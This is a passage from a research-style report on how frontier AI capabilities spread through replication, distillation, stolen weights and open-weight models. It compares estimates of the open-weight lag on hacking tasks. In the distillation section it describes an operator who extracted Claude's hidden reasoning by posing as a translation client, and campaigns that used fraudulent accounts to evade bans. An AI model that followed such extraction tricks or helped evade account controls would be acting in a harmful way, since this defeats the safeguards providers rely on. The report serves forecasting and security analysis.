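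Pan's team had reproduced an effect of R1's training method, but not R1's full abilities. R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as TinyZero's model, and it can solve competition mathematics and write software. The $30 figure also excluded the cost of the starting model, which Alibaba had already trained and given away. DeepSeek later said its own reinforcement learning cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

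Hugging Face's Open R1 project had the more ambitious aim of rebuilding the whole process behind DeepSeek's R1 in public. By May 2025 it had completed the first of three planned steps. It had collected about 350,000 of R1's worked solutions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. That model matched one of R1's small offshoots, which DeepSeek had produced at the same size and in the same way, so the project had replicated the offshoot but not R1 itself.

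These projects showed that the technique had spread, which matters for forecasting who will be able to build reasoning models later, but they did not show that their makers could build R1. R1's weights were already public, so no one who wanted its abilities had to wait for a reproduction. Within days of R1, Moonshot published Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained by a similar method. This got less attention than the reproductions but was more important as evidence of production capacity. Moonshot had done the work before R1 came out, so this was a case of multiple discovery, which a count of R1 reproductions would leave out.

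DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that a model with 32 billion parameters solved 47% of the problems on a hard American mathematics exam after being trained by reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead trained the same starting model on R1's worked solutions, it solved 72.6%. For a developer with a smaller model, copying a stronger model's answers worked better than repeating the process that had produced them.

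### Distillation leaves no attempt to count

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many prompts, discarding the bad answers, and training its own weaker model to produce the good ones. The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning, or generate the practice tasks. Developers routinely use these methods on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

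Replication can require very little data. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made a reasoning model called s1 by training an Alibaba model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. It worked because the Alibaba model already had most of the knowledge it needed. The same examples would have improved a weak model very little.

Worked solutions are particularly valuable, so developers of closed models often hide them. Anthropic usually shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning. According to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), one operator got around this by posing as a translation client and asking for the model's preceding "working memory" in Japanese, written only in katakana.

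A distilled model wouldn't count as a replication under Cottier's definition, because its architecture can be completely different from the stronger model's. Its developer also has no reason to announce the distillation, particularly if the stronger model's provider forbids it, and the model appears under a new name as an ordinary release. Only the stronger model's provider can notice the distillation, by looking for unusual patterns in its own traffic.

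### The accusations of 2026

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude. In June it also accused Alibaba, in a letter to US senators summarised in ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). It gave a larger figure for Alibaba in September, according to a Reuters report published by Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

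| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Accusation made |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |

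The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The September total for all five campaigns was nearly 200 million.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says resellers run networks of accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts at once, replace each account as soon as Anthropic bans it, and mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In September it also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on the replies. Such traffic would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

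On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and added StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

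China's commerce ministry said the accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Chinese officials had already insisted in July that the country's progress was independent, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Other critics pointed out that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output, which is relevant to whether distillation is theft but not to whether it happened.

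### How much does distillation explain?

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' development. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Without access to American models, Chinese developers would fall behind fairly quickly if the agencies are right, but would lose some time and money if distillation is only a convenience. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which view is closer to the truth.

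The number of exchanges is a weak indicator of how much capability spread. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 150 times the number of examples used to train s1. But if each exchange had 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), they would come to about 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. So the same number looks large for fine-tuning and negligible for initial training. The effect depends on which answers a developer got and what it did with them, and outsiders can't see either.

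The agencies' advisory also has a problem with dates. It lists the American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Every Claude model on the list came out after R1's release in January 2025, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wasn't released until that September. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. But DeepSeek could not have used these Claude models to train the original R1, the version that surprised people.

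Timing also came up in the dispute over Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that his company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in the 15 days since Fable 5's release. This is a good argument against Fable accounting for most of K3, since basic training on a model that size would take much longer, but a weaker argument against Moonshot having used Fable at all, because distillation can come at the very end. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

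According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested this claim on hacking. He used ten scenarios based on unpublished flaws that his team had found, including one that allowed an account takeover at a large American bank. Z.AI's GLM 5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the model from which Z.AI had allegedly distilled it. Because the flaws were unpublished, Z.AI could not have trained on the answers.

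Lebovic concludes that a distilled model can surpass its source. That is plausible, since a developer can add its own reinforcement learning after distillation. But the result is equally consistent with Z.AI's own work mattering more than anything it took from Claude. Ten scenarios are also too few to rank the models in general, and newer American models still did better than GLM 5.1.

Kimi K3's results give some support to the opposite view. It did well on general benchmarks but trailed the leading American models badly in government tests of hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the difference, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests and so Moonshot could have collected few answers to them. If so, safeguards on a closed model would also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills to models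 distilled from it. However, Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking or found it harder. The distillation explanation also fits poorly with GLM 5.1's results.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export controls it supports. The accused companies and the Chinese government have obvious reasons to deny the accusations. Still, the accusations are detailed enough that some large-scale distillation probably took place. Nobody has published the evidence needed to support the claim that distillation was the core of Chinese AI development, such as a comparison of models trained with and without the disputed data.

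### Stolen weights

Theft would transfer a model faster than any other route except open release. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights would fill about 350 gigabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could carry in 47 minutes. Meta needed 23 months to match GPT-3. The thief would also get an exact copy, including any dangerous abilities that the developer had kept behind safeguards.

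There is no public count of model thefts. Cottier left espionage and leaks out of his study because they didn't seem to have mattered so far, though he recommended further research on them. One security expert whose view he considered couldn't think of a stolen model, but added that a victim would probably have kept quiet. A thief would also have reason to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed case, but this is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

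The known leaks became public because someone posted the files. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were on a file-sharing network. A year later an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it. If either person had sold the weights privately, the public might never have found out.

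Forecasters can't account for the theft of model weights by studying public data more closely. The best available substitute is to judge how well each developer protects its weights and which groups could get past those protections, then assign theft its own probability. That estimate will be rough, but leaving theft out amounts to setting its probability at zero.

### Who replicates, and when they stop

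Even a successful replication may provide little evidence about a specific danger. Meta compared OPT-175B with GPT-3 on general language tests, but two models that score alike on those could differ greatly at finding software flaws. TinyZero's model learned to play a number game, which doesn't show whether it can hack. A replication is evidence that a hacking ability has spread only if someone tests the new model on hacking.

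Publicly announced replications also come from a narrow group of actors. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of GPT-3's class came from a company with more than $10 million and a serious interest in machine learning, or from a partnership that included one. He thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had secret projects, though he knew of none. An agency that matched a dangerous model would have no reason to announce it, and most criminal groups can't afford to try.

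A replication proves that a team can produce a model, but it doesn't show who will use it. About ten organisations had trained a model of GPT-3's class by mid-2022. After Meta finished OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, it offered the weights to researchers on request, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could get them. Sharing the weights widened access more than the replication itself did.

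Replication attempts can also stop just as access becomes easiest. In February 2023 Meta reported that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. After the weights leaked, few people had any reason to spend millions of dollars replicating GPT-3. Someone monitoring these attempts would have seen interest fade, even though anyone with a good home computer could now run a better model.

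Falling computing requirements would have given an earlier warning. In March 2022, before OPT-175B appeared, DeepMind published research showing how to train models more efficiently. Cottier calculated that this cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 to about a third, and he expected roughly 20 more developers to match it by August 2024. To find out when developers begin to match a model, a forecaster should record the first one that performs as well on the task of concern, however its developer made it. For GPT-3, that would have moved the date from May 2022 to December 2020, though nobody outside DeepMind could have known until a year later.

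## How far behind the frontier are openly available models on dangerous tasks?

After GPT-3, the most informative date was when another developer first matched its performance. The equivalent measure for open-weight models is the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. Governments track this lag because nobody can withdraw a dangerous open-weight model once it is released. The lag is roughly how long defenders with access to the best closed models have to fix their systems.

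### Calculating a lag

A tester chooses a set of tasks, gives the same ones to closed and open-weight models, and notes when each model came out. For a score *s*,

lag = date an open-weight model first scored *s* − date a closed model first scored *s*

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier, on February 5. On CAISI's wider set of tests, which also covers mathematics, science and software engineering, the closest match was GPT-5.2, released on December 11, 2025, which makes the lag 6.1 months.

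Like the economists' usage lag, the capability lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. But a capability lag can be short even if hardly anyone runs the follower's model.

Estimates of how far an open model lags depend on which earlier model it is compared with, because scores rarely match exactly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. Kimi's lag is five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher, and more than eight if counted from GPT-5, which scored lower.

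### The British tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first analysis of the gap between open-weight and frontier models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

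The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, including finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking encryption, and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code).

| Level | Tasks | Experience a person would typically need |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | A technical background but little security work |
| Apprentice | 25 | 1–3 years in security |
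| Practitioner | 19 | 3–10 years |
| Expert | 8 | 10 years or more |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The expert level matters most for serious attacks, but it has only eight tasks, so each one changes a model's score by 12.5 percentage points.

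The second part used "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a frontier hacking model. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on the range, so AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months applies only to GLM-5.2, the better of the two.

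For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the 2025 figures come from internal tests, and two models are weak evidence of a trend.

AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The ranges also have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company's network could be much harder to attack, though many real networks are poorly defended.

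The study covers only hacking, and its closest matches were closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of defenders, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

### How CAISI puts models on one scale

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. To combine several tests it used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time, using the record of who answered what. CAISI treats models as the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

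*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, a model 200 points stronger would succeed about 76% of the time, and one 400 points stronger about 91%. An open-weight model's lag is how much earlier the American trend reached the same score.

The formula gives each model only one number for hacking, although hacking involves several skills. These are the results on CAISI's two main hacking benchmarks, in percent:

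| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful exploit it can. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles from a teaching platform. Mythos Preview leads by a wide margin on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 leads on CTF-Archive. GLM-5.2 is last on both, but it is much closer to Opus 4.8 on CTF-Archive than on ExploitBench.

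### Kimi K3's uneven results

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it stronger than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. They first published their assessment on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into full exploits | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
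| Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without producing a full exploit, which is one that lets an attacker run any code on the target. The benchmark has 16 milestones for each flaw, such as crashing the program or reading its memory, and gives a model credit for each one it reaches. K3's score is not far below Opus 4.8's 38%, though the two results come from separate test runs. K3's lag in full exploits could not be calculated because it had not yet produced any, so only the time that had passed so far could be measured.

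Yet K3 completed an entire network attack in one of its ten runs, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests. The targets probably explain part of the difference. The designers of the test network, "The Last Ones", deliberately left a path through it, whereas V8 is a hardened product that Google's engineers constantly repair. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. That may matter more than the V8 result to a ransomware gang that preys on such companies.

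### Why estimates range from four months to seven

Epoch AI has estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in both general ability and hacking. In general ability, the average lag was four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model released so far and measured the time back to the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Its October 2025 estimate, which used data from 2023 onwards, was three months.

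The lag for hacking is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a separate hacking index. According to Mantell and Stewart's summary in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. The leaders in October scored 171.

Lyptus Research, a group of safety researchers, used 291 hacking tasks to estimate that open models were about 5.7 months behind the frontier, according to The Decoder.

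| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 / DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 / 5 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 / DeepSeek V4-Pro | Almost 7 / over 7 |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | Open models in general | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, all subjects | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 |
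| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from different definitions of catching up. Epoch's general estimate uses a generous definition. Epoch recalculates its index many times, each time on a random resample of the test results, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open-weight model can therefore count as level even when the closed model is very probably better. If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months instead of four. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

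The measured lag also depends on the end date. AISI counts from one release to another, so its lag for GLM-5.2 will never change. Mantell and Stewart count back from October, although GLM-5.3 was already out by mid-September. Counting to GLM-5.3's release would shorten their lag by about a month or more, and counting to today would lengthen it.

The measured lag also depends on the tasks chosen. The roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's hacking index mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, which was K3's weak point, while AISI's short tasks cover a wider mix. Open-weight models also seem to be further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once. Among closed models, Irregular had first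 seen this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, about nine months before the first assessments of GLM-5.3. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

CAISI and Epoch disagree about whether open-weight models are further behind on hacking than in general. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 is four months behind on hacking and six months behind in general. Epoch estimates a longer lag on hacking (six to seven months) than in general (four months), but its two estimates use different models, dates and rules for deciding when one model matches another. Neither comparison is enough to conclude that open-weight developers are particularly good or bad at making models that can hack.

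The gap between Chinese and American models differs from the gap between open and closed models, though some reports treat the two as the same. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. But some Chinese models are closed, and some of the best open-weight models, especially in the earlier years, were American.

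Lyptus measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can handle, in hours of human work. It finds that the frontier's time horizon on hacking tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models lag the frontier by the same 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

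### Biology has no comparable figure

None of these studies gives a lag for biological weapons, where the consequences could be worst. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the model answers, which an attacker can change anyway by removing its refusals.

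OpenAI's gpt-oss allows a very rough estimate of the lag. In external biology tests, the versions that OpenAI had modified to imitate an attacker performed about as well as its closed model o3. OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and gpt-oss on August 5, so the lag was 111 days, or 3.6 months. It would be longer if another closed model had reached the same level before o3. Because OpenAI made both models, the figure reflects when it chose to release them as much as how quickly others could catch up.

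General science tests are little help in measuring this lag. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Opus 4.8, which is newer and generally stronger than Opus 4.6. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish the models, and a lag calculated from it would be close to zero.

### Lucky results and unfinished catch-ups

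A lag depends on when a model first reaches a score, and that first result can be a fluke. K3's one complete network attack in ten attempts could be one. A model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If testers gave five such models ten attempts each, there would be a 92% chance that at least one model succeeded. A lucky result makes the lag look too short if the model is open-weight and too long if it is closed.

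Testers could require success in half of all runs, a standard that K3 would fail and the two best American models would pass. That would give a steadier date, but possibly one too late for defenders, because an attacker who can try ten companies may be satisfied with breaking into one.

There is also a difference between looking backward and looking forward. A backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was where open-weight models are now. A forecaster usually wants to know how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier, and the two can be far apart after a sudden jump. Here is an example with invented scores:

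| Score | Closed model reaches it | Open-weight model reaches it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | January | June | 5 months |
| 60 | May | November | 6 months |
| 80 | June | September of the following year | 15 months |

In June, the backward-looking lag is five months, but open-weight models take another 15 months to reach June's frontier. The average catch-up time is misleading for longer, because an analyst who calculates it in December counts the two completed catch-ups, of five and six months, and leaves out the slow, unfinished one.

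Mythos Preview was such a jump, about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to April 2026 gives a forecast that open-weight models would match it between August and November. If they had kept to their old pace, the extra seven months would have moved that forecast to between March and June 2027. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that models with similar abilities had arrived by September, which is much closer to the first forecast.

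### Were GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 underrated?

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance, including their choice of instructions, harness and token limit. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' results and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI recommends. Official scores for the same model can also differ. GLM-5.2 got 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint report on K3 two weeks later.

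Token budgets can affect measured time horizons more than the lag itself does. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase would normally take about ten months. If testers gave a closed model the larger budget and an equally capable open-weight model the smaller one, they could measure a lag of most of a year where none exists.

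To check whether the token budget affected the lag on its short tasks, AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks in its collection and 20 times as many tokens. The closed models closest to the open ones stayed the same. A larger budget seems to help both kinds of model, so it probably affects the lag much less than it affects either score.

Some other testers have rated open-weight models more highly. GLM-5.1, an older model than GLM-5.2, beat Opus 4.6 on Lebovic's ten scenarios, which would imply a lag of two months at most. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation that found Kimi K2.5 competitive on structured security tasks with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were at most about two months older. However, "competitive" is a weaker claim than "equal", and open-weight models tend to do best on structured tasks.

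Testers may have underrated K3. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests, and its overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench, so the score has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. But bad luck is a poor explanation for K3's failure to produce a full exploit for any of the 41 flaws. If each flaw were an independent trial, a model with a true success rate above 7% would have less than a 5% chance of failing all 41. The leading models succeeded about half the time, and only a much better harness or further training could close a gap that large.

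The official testers disabled the outer safeguards that ordinary customers of closed models face, such as filters that block hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. A criminal usually can't do that with a hosted American model but can run K3 or GLM-5.2 with almost no restrictions. The measured lag therefore overstates the closed models' practical advantage for that criminal, who may even find an open-weight model more useful.

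### Why the real gap may be wider

Developers can train a model to do better on public benchmarks without improving it as much at other tasks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers optimize more aggressively for the public ones. If so, public benchmarks make the lag between open-weight and closed models look shorter than it is.

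CAISI's software results fit this explanation. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months or less. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight coding model, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on a public software benchmark and by 36 on PortBench. Some of this difference may be because PortBench is harder, which leaves more room for models to differ.

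Memory can also help a model answer correctly. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which could point it to the planted flaw. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, because the model saw the original code in training. Pogorelec notes that Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models. So memory makes both open and closed models look better at finding flaws, and it biases the measured lag between them only if one kind relies on it more.

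Leading developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch's index can't include models with few public test results. The closed frontier may therefore have reached a given level earlier than release dates suggest. DeepMind, for example, kept Gopher secret for a year. The technical lag starts when the first model exists, but defenders' time to prepare starts when they get access to it. If a developer finished a model in January and gave it to defenders in April, and an open-weight rival matched it in September, the technical lag would be eight months, but defenders would have had five months to prepare.

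### What a lag can tell a forecaster

Capability lags measure the capability of concern much better than downloads or papers do, because testers can choose tasks that resemble it. The right tasks depend on the threat. A forecaster worried about attacks on badly defended companies should give more weight to K3's performance on the simulated network than to its failure to build V8 exploits. The V8 result matters more for forecasting attacks on browsers.

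A lag shows when a capability became available to anyone with suitable hardware and skill. It doesn't identify dangerous actors or show whether anyone uses the model. Groups that lack the processors to run GLM-5.2 will have to wait longer. A group that rents the closed model through an intermediary doesn't have to wait, so even a lag of a year would give no protection against it.

Measurements of the lag also tend to come late. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated July 8, 22 days after anyone could download the model. Testing a model while it is still only a hosted service, as with K3, helps a little, but four days is too short for most companies to repair anything. For more warning, a forecaster has to start from a new closed model and add a range of past lags, wide enough to allow for a jump like Mythos Preview's. The warning then comes months before anyone can test the open-weight model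 that will match the closed one.

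## Who has the hardware, money and skill to use or build these models?

The number of actors with suitable hardware and skill depends on whether they want to run a finished model or train a new one. One rented server can run the largest open-weight models, but training a frontier model takes a data centre that may cost billions of dollars. An indicator of who can run models is therefore a poor guide to who can train them, and vice versa.

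### The smallest machine that runs Kimi K3

The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, which are processors specialised for AI. The model can run on fewer. The cloud company Hyperstack explains that Moonshot recommends such large groups of connected processors because they run the model more efficiently.

The minimum hardware depends on memory. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. This makes the model faster but doesn't save memory, because different tokens need different parameters. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, the file would be about 1,400 gigabytes, but it is 1,561 gigabytes because Moonshot left some parts of the model uncompressed.

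| Nvidia processors | Total memory | Can they run K3? | Rental price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | No, they are 25 GB short | – |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | Yes | $53.92 (November 2026) |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | Yes | – |
| 32 H100s (an older chip) | 2,560 GB | Yes | $64 (July), $70.40 (November) |

The November prices come from Spheron, another cloud company, and the July price from Hyperstack. Both rent out hardware and have an interest in making the job look easy. But Hyperstack describes a run on July 28, the day after Moonshot published the weights, in which the model was ready for requests eleven minutes after the software started. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of the vLLM software, also gives eight B300s as the easiest way to run K3.

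Commey notes that effective access to K3 takes computing power as well as the file, but a Hyperstack customer could have obtained the two a day apart. Renting eight B300s at Spheron's price costs about $1,300 a day, which an established ransomware gang could afford but most teenagers could not. The gang would still have to find a company willing to rent to it, or hide its identity.

### What an attack costs

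Actors who use a model only occasionally can send requests to a company that runs it for many customers and charges by the token, so they don't need a whole server. The host doesn't have to be the developer. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how one small host offered K3 from release day without a partnership with Moonshot. According to TechInformed, K3's licence requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, but doesn't require one for internal use.

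AISI calculated the cost of its hacking tests at the developers' advertised prices. It also compared the cost per task within each of two pairs of models, using only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time.

| Pair | Simulated network attack (100 million tokens) | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / GLM-5.2 | $85 / $46 | $15.17 / $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 / DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 / $1.19 | $12.50 / $0.28 |

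AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its real costs may have differed. Even $85 is very little for work that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network on its $1.19 run as Opus did, though. If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. DeepSeek's runs are about 71 times cheaper, so an attacker would spend less per success with it even if it succeeded only one-seventieth as often. But if it gets stuck at the same step every time, *p* is zero and more runs won't help, so price is a useful indicator only for models that can already do the task.

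### What fits on a home computer

People who run a model at home avoid a cloud company's checks and leave it no records of their use. Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. The data end in August 2025, and Epoch AI's review of 2025 gives the lag as "a year or less". The best open-weight models of any size have been about four months behind the frontier in 2026, so it may take another two to eight months before a home computer can run a model with the same capability.

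One of the models in the data is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters, released in July 2025. It scored 53 on an index that combines several benchmarks, one point above OpenAI's o1 from the previous December, a lag of just under eight months. On the GPQA science questions it scored 71%, below o1's 75%. By contrast, K3 would fill the memory of 49 such cards.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. None of its four measures tests hacking specifically. If the same lag applied to hacking, a model running on a home computer would match the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, between August 2026 and February 2027. That is a rough guess, and those dates are probably too early for long attacks, where even the large open-weight models are further behind.

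### Who owns the chips for training?

Training needs far more processors at once. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share of the capacity to train frontier models may differ. *AI Chip Owners*, also by Epoch AI, notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. A count of owners would make OpenAI, for example, look much weaker than it is.

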